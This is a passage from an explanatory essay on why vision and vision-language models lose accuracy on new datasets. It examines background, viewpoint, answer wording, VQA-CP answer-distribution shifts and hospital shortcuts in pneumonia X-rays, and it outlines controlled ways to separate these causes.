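| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Also a new size | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changes in size and viewpoint lowered accuracy the most for all 18 models tested. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a new viewpoint lowers accuracy without making models rely more on the background, because the share of errors driven by the background stays about the same. But when total errors rise and that share holds steady, the number of background-driven errors rises too. For one model, these errors rose from 7.5% to 12.4% of all images.

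Some of the increase in evidence outside the animal as it gets smaller comes from the measurement itself. A smaller animal leaves more background in the picture, so even randomly scattered evidence would fall outside the animal more often.

COVAR shows that viewpoint and size can cause losses as large as CounterAnimal's, but it doesn't show that they caused CounterAnimal's losses. Showing that would require measuring how much the animals' size and viewpoint differ between CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs.

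### How much of the drop is due to background

There is better evidence that background has some effect. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a test of OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The birds' poses and colours did not change, so they could not have caused these differences. But if the captions used the words "waterbird" and "landbird", CLIP may have been matching the word "water" to the water in the background, which would make the effect larger than it is for ordinary animal names.

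The finding that CLIP models do worse on CounterAnimal's hard photographs still holds, and background probably contributes to the drop, but how much is uncertain. Removing the background and enlarging the animal reduced one model's 15-point drop by 6.5 points, while cropping barely reduced the drop for another. The evidence does not support using the whole drop as a measure of reliance on background, as recent work such as *SwordBench* (2026) still does.

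### Correct answers in the wrong words

In visual question answering, datasets often have different rules about what counts as an answer. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on one of four datasets at a time (VQAv2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz) and tested them on the others. The models generally did worse on datasets they had not been fine-tuned on, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned to solve a particular benchmark more than the general task.

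Part of that loss comes from the limited set of answers a model can give. Many models of this period treated question answering as classification, choosing from a fixed list of answers common in their training data. If the reference answer in the new dataset is not on the list, the model cannot be right. Suppose a model would answer 70% of questions correctly in either dataset if its list included every answer, but the list covers only 75% of the new dataset's questions. If the questions with missing answers are as hard as the rest, its measured accuracy will be 0.70 × 0.75, or about 53%, a drop of about 17 points caused entirely by the answer list.

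Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also tested versions of the models that write their answers word by word, and these usually generalised better to a new dataset. This is consistent with the fixed answer list being part of the problem, though such models still tend to copy the style of their training answers.

Exact matching adds further errors. A model that has learned to answer "couch" will be marked wrong wherever the reference says "sofa", and "yes" may fail to match "yes, it is". VQAv2 reduces this problem by collecting ten answers to each question, whereas GQA has only one. When Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues asked people to judge the models' responses, they found that automatic scoring had repeatedly rejected correct answers. The models still did worse on unfamiliar datasets, so strict scoring explains only some of the loss.

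Current VLMs write free text, so a fixed list is seldom the cause now, but a correct answer can still be worded differently from the reference. In the kitchen test, "a dozen" should match "12". If models give answers like "a dozen" only for large groups of mugs, and the overlap photographs show larger groups than the controls, strict matching will add errors mainly to the overlap photographs.

### When everyone knows how the test was made

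*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018) introduced VQA-CP as a test for models that guess from the wording of a question. VQA-CP rearranges the questions in VQA so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there" have the answer "yes", most of the test questions might have the answer "no". A model that has learned to say "yes" without using the image will then do badly. Because only the distribution of answers changes, while the photographs and question writers stay the same, VQA-CP gives a much cleaner comparison than a move to another dataset.

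Its weakness is that researchers know which way the answers change. Suppose "yes" is right for 80% of the training questions of one type but only 20% of the test questions of that type. A rule that always gives the rarer training answer scores 80% on those test questions without using the photographs. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that several published methods relied on this knowledge, some less openly than others. They also showed that very simple methods, including one that generates answers at random, could beat the best published results on some types of question.

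They found two other practices that made results look better. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so researchers often used the test set to choose their settings. Researchers also often retrained the model on data with ordinary answer patterns before reporting its score on ordinary questions. The two reported scores therefore came from different models, and they didn't show whether the model that did well on VQA-CP had become worse on ordinary questions.

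Given these results, a higher score on VQA-CP could come from better use of the image or from a bias in the opposite direction, so some methods tested on it may still be useful. A second test set in which "yes" is right 80% of the time would distinguish the two explanations, because the rule that scored 80% on the first set would score only 20% on the second.

### Recognising the hospital

Medical imaging has an older example of a model that used the source as a clue. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to classify images, with no language component, on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University's hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly better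 on new X-rays from hospitals they had trained on than on X-rays from elsewhere.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it.

About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's, so nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. This ranking is useless in Indiana, where all the images come from one source, so the network's lower score there may not mean it was worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana's patients.

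Zech and colleagues showed that a network could easily learn to identify which hospital an image came from. Their network was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Some of the identifying information was in the corners of the images, where technicians place small metal markers to show left and right.

This shows only that the clue was available. To test whether the pneumonia network used it, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With the tenfold difference, the network scored higher on new images from the same hospitals but did not improve in the same way on images from Indiana. Since they had changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital, this is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

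The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 still has other possible causes. Software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, while people coded the Indiana reports, so the two methods could label a borderline case differently. The patients and equipment also differed. The networks are also old, so the figures are not estimates for current models.

A VLM that answers questions about X-rays could use all the same clues, plus any in the questions. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model used clues in the questions to beat radiologists without seeing an image. Testing such a VLM at a second hospital with newly written questions changes the patients, the scanners and the wording at once. Keeping the same question templates and labelling rules at both hospitals, and balancing the answers within each, would make a drop in performance much easier to interpret.

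### Separating the causes

The most direct remedy is to change one factor at a time. The kitchen researcher could photograph six mugs overlapping and then standing apart, with the same light, camera and distance, then repeat both photographs from twice as far away. If the VLM miscounts 20% of the near photographs with mugs apart and 30% of those with overlap, overlap adds 10 points to the error rate. If it miscounts 40% and 70% of the distant photographs, where the mugs appear smaller, overlap adds 30 points. She would miss this difference if she varied overlap only at the nearer distance. To test the answer format as well, she could ask for a number and then ask a yes/no question about each of the four kinds of photograph.

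Staged photographs give her this control, but they may all look like her own kitchen. Editing existing images allows more variety. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes a set made from ImageNet photographs in which the object's size and background change while the label and image size stay fixed. One version removes the objects from images of classes with strong associations, such as gondolas and volleyballs, and uses what is left as backgrounds. This can show whether a misleading scene does more harm than a random one.

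Editing adds a new difference, so the controls should be edited too. If the researcher uses an editing model to push mugs together, she should also use it to move mugs in the controls without making them overlap. Someone who can't see the VLM's answers should then check that the number of mugs is still correct in both groups.

Where neither staging nor editing is practical, people can label the features that might matter. Vishniakov and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people marked 16 such features, including pose, size, lighting and whether something blocks the object. For each feature, Vishniakov and colleagues calculated an error ratio:

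(1 − accuracy on images with the feature) / (1 − accuracy on all images).

CLIP models had lower ratios than ImageNet-trained models, but they did not necessarily lose fewer points. If an ImageNet-trained model's error rate rises from 15% to 30%, its ratio is 2.0 and its excess over the average is 15 points. If a CLIP model's error rate rises from 33% to 50%, its ratio is only 1.5 but its excess is 17 points. A report should give the error rates themselves so readers can calculate both.

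Using several external sources helps if their flaws differ. Suppose overlap adds errors in holiday-cottage advertisements, in photographs from a restaurant's kitchen and in the researcher's own pictures. A labelling rule used only for the advertisements can't explain all three results. Each source needs its own controls, and the researcher should report the increase in errors for each source separately, because an average could hide a source where overlap made no difference. If the same person labelled all three sets, however, a mistake in that person's labelling rule could still explain all three results.

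Finally, she should score answers by their meaning. For counts, a short program can treat "6", "six" and "half a dozen" as equal. For open answers, she may need people or a language model as a judge that doesn't know which source or group an answer came from. She should have people check a sample from each group, because a judge that accepts "several" as a count of six would hide more errors in the overlap photographs if that is where the VLM gives vague answers. Reporting the exact-match score with the judged score shows how much of any change between sources was only a change of wording.
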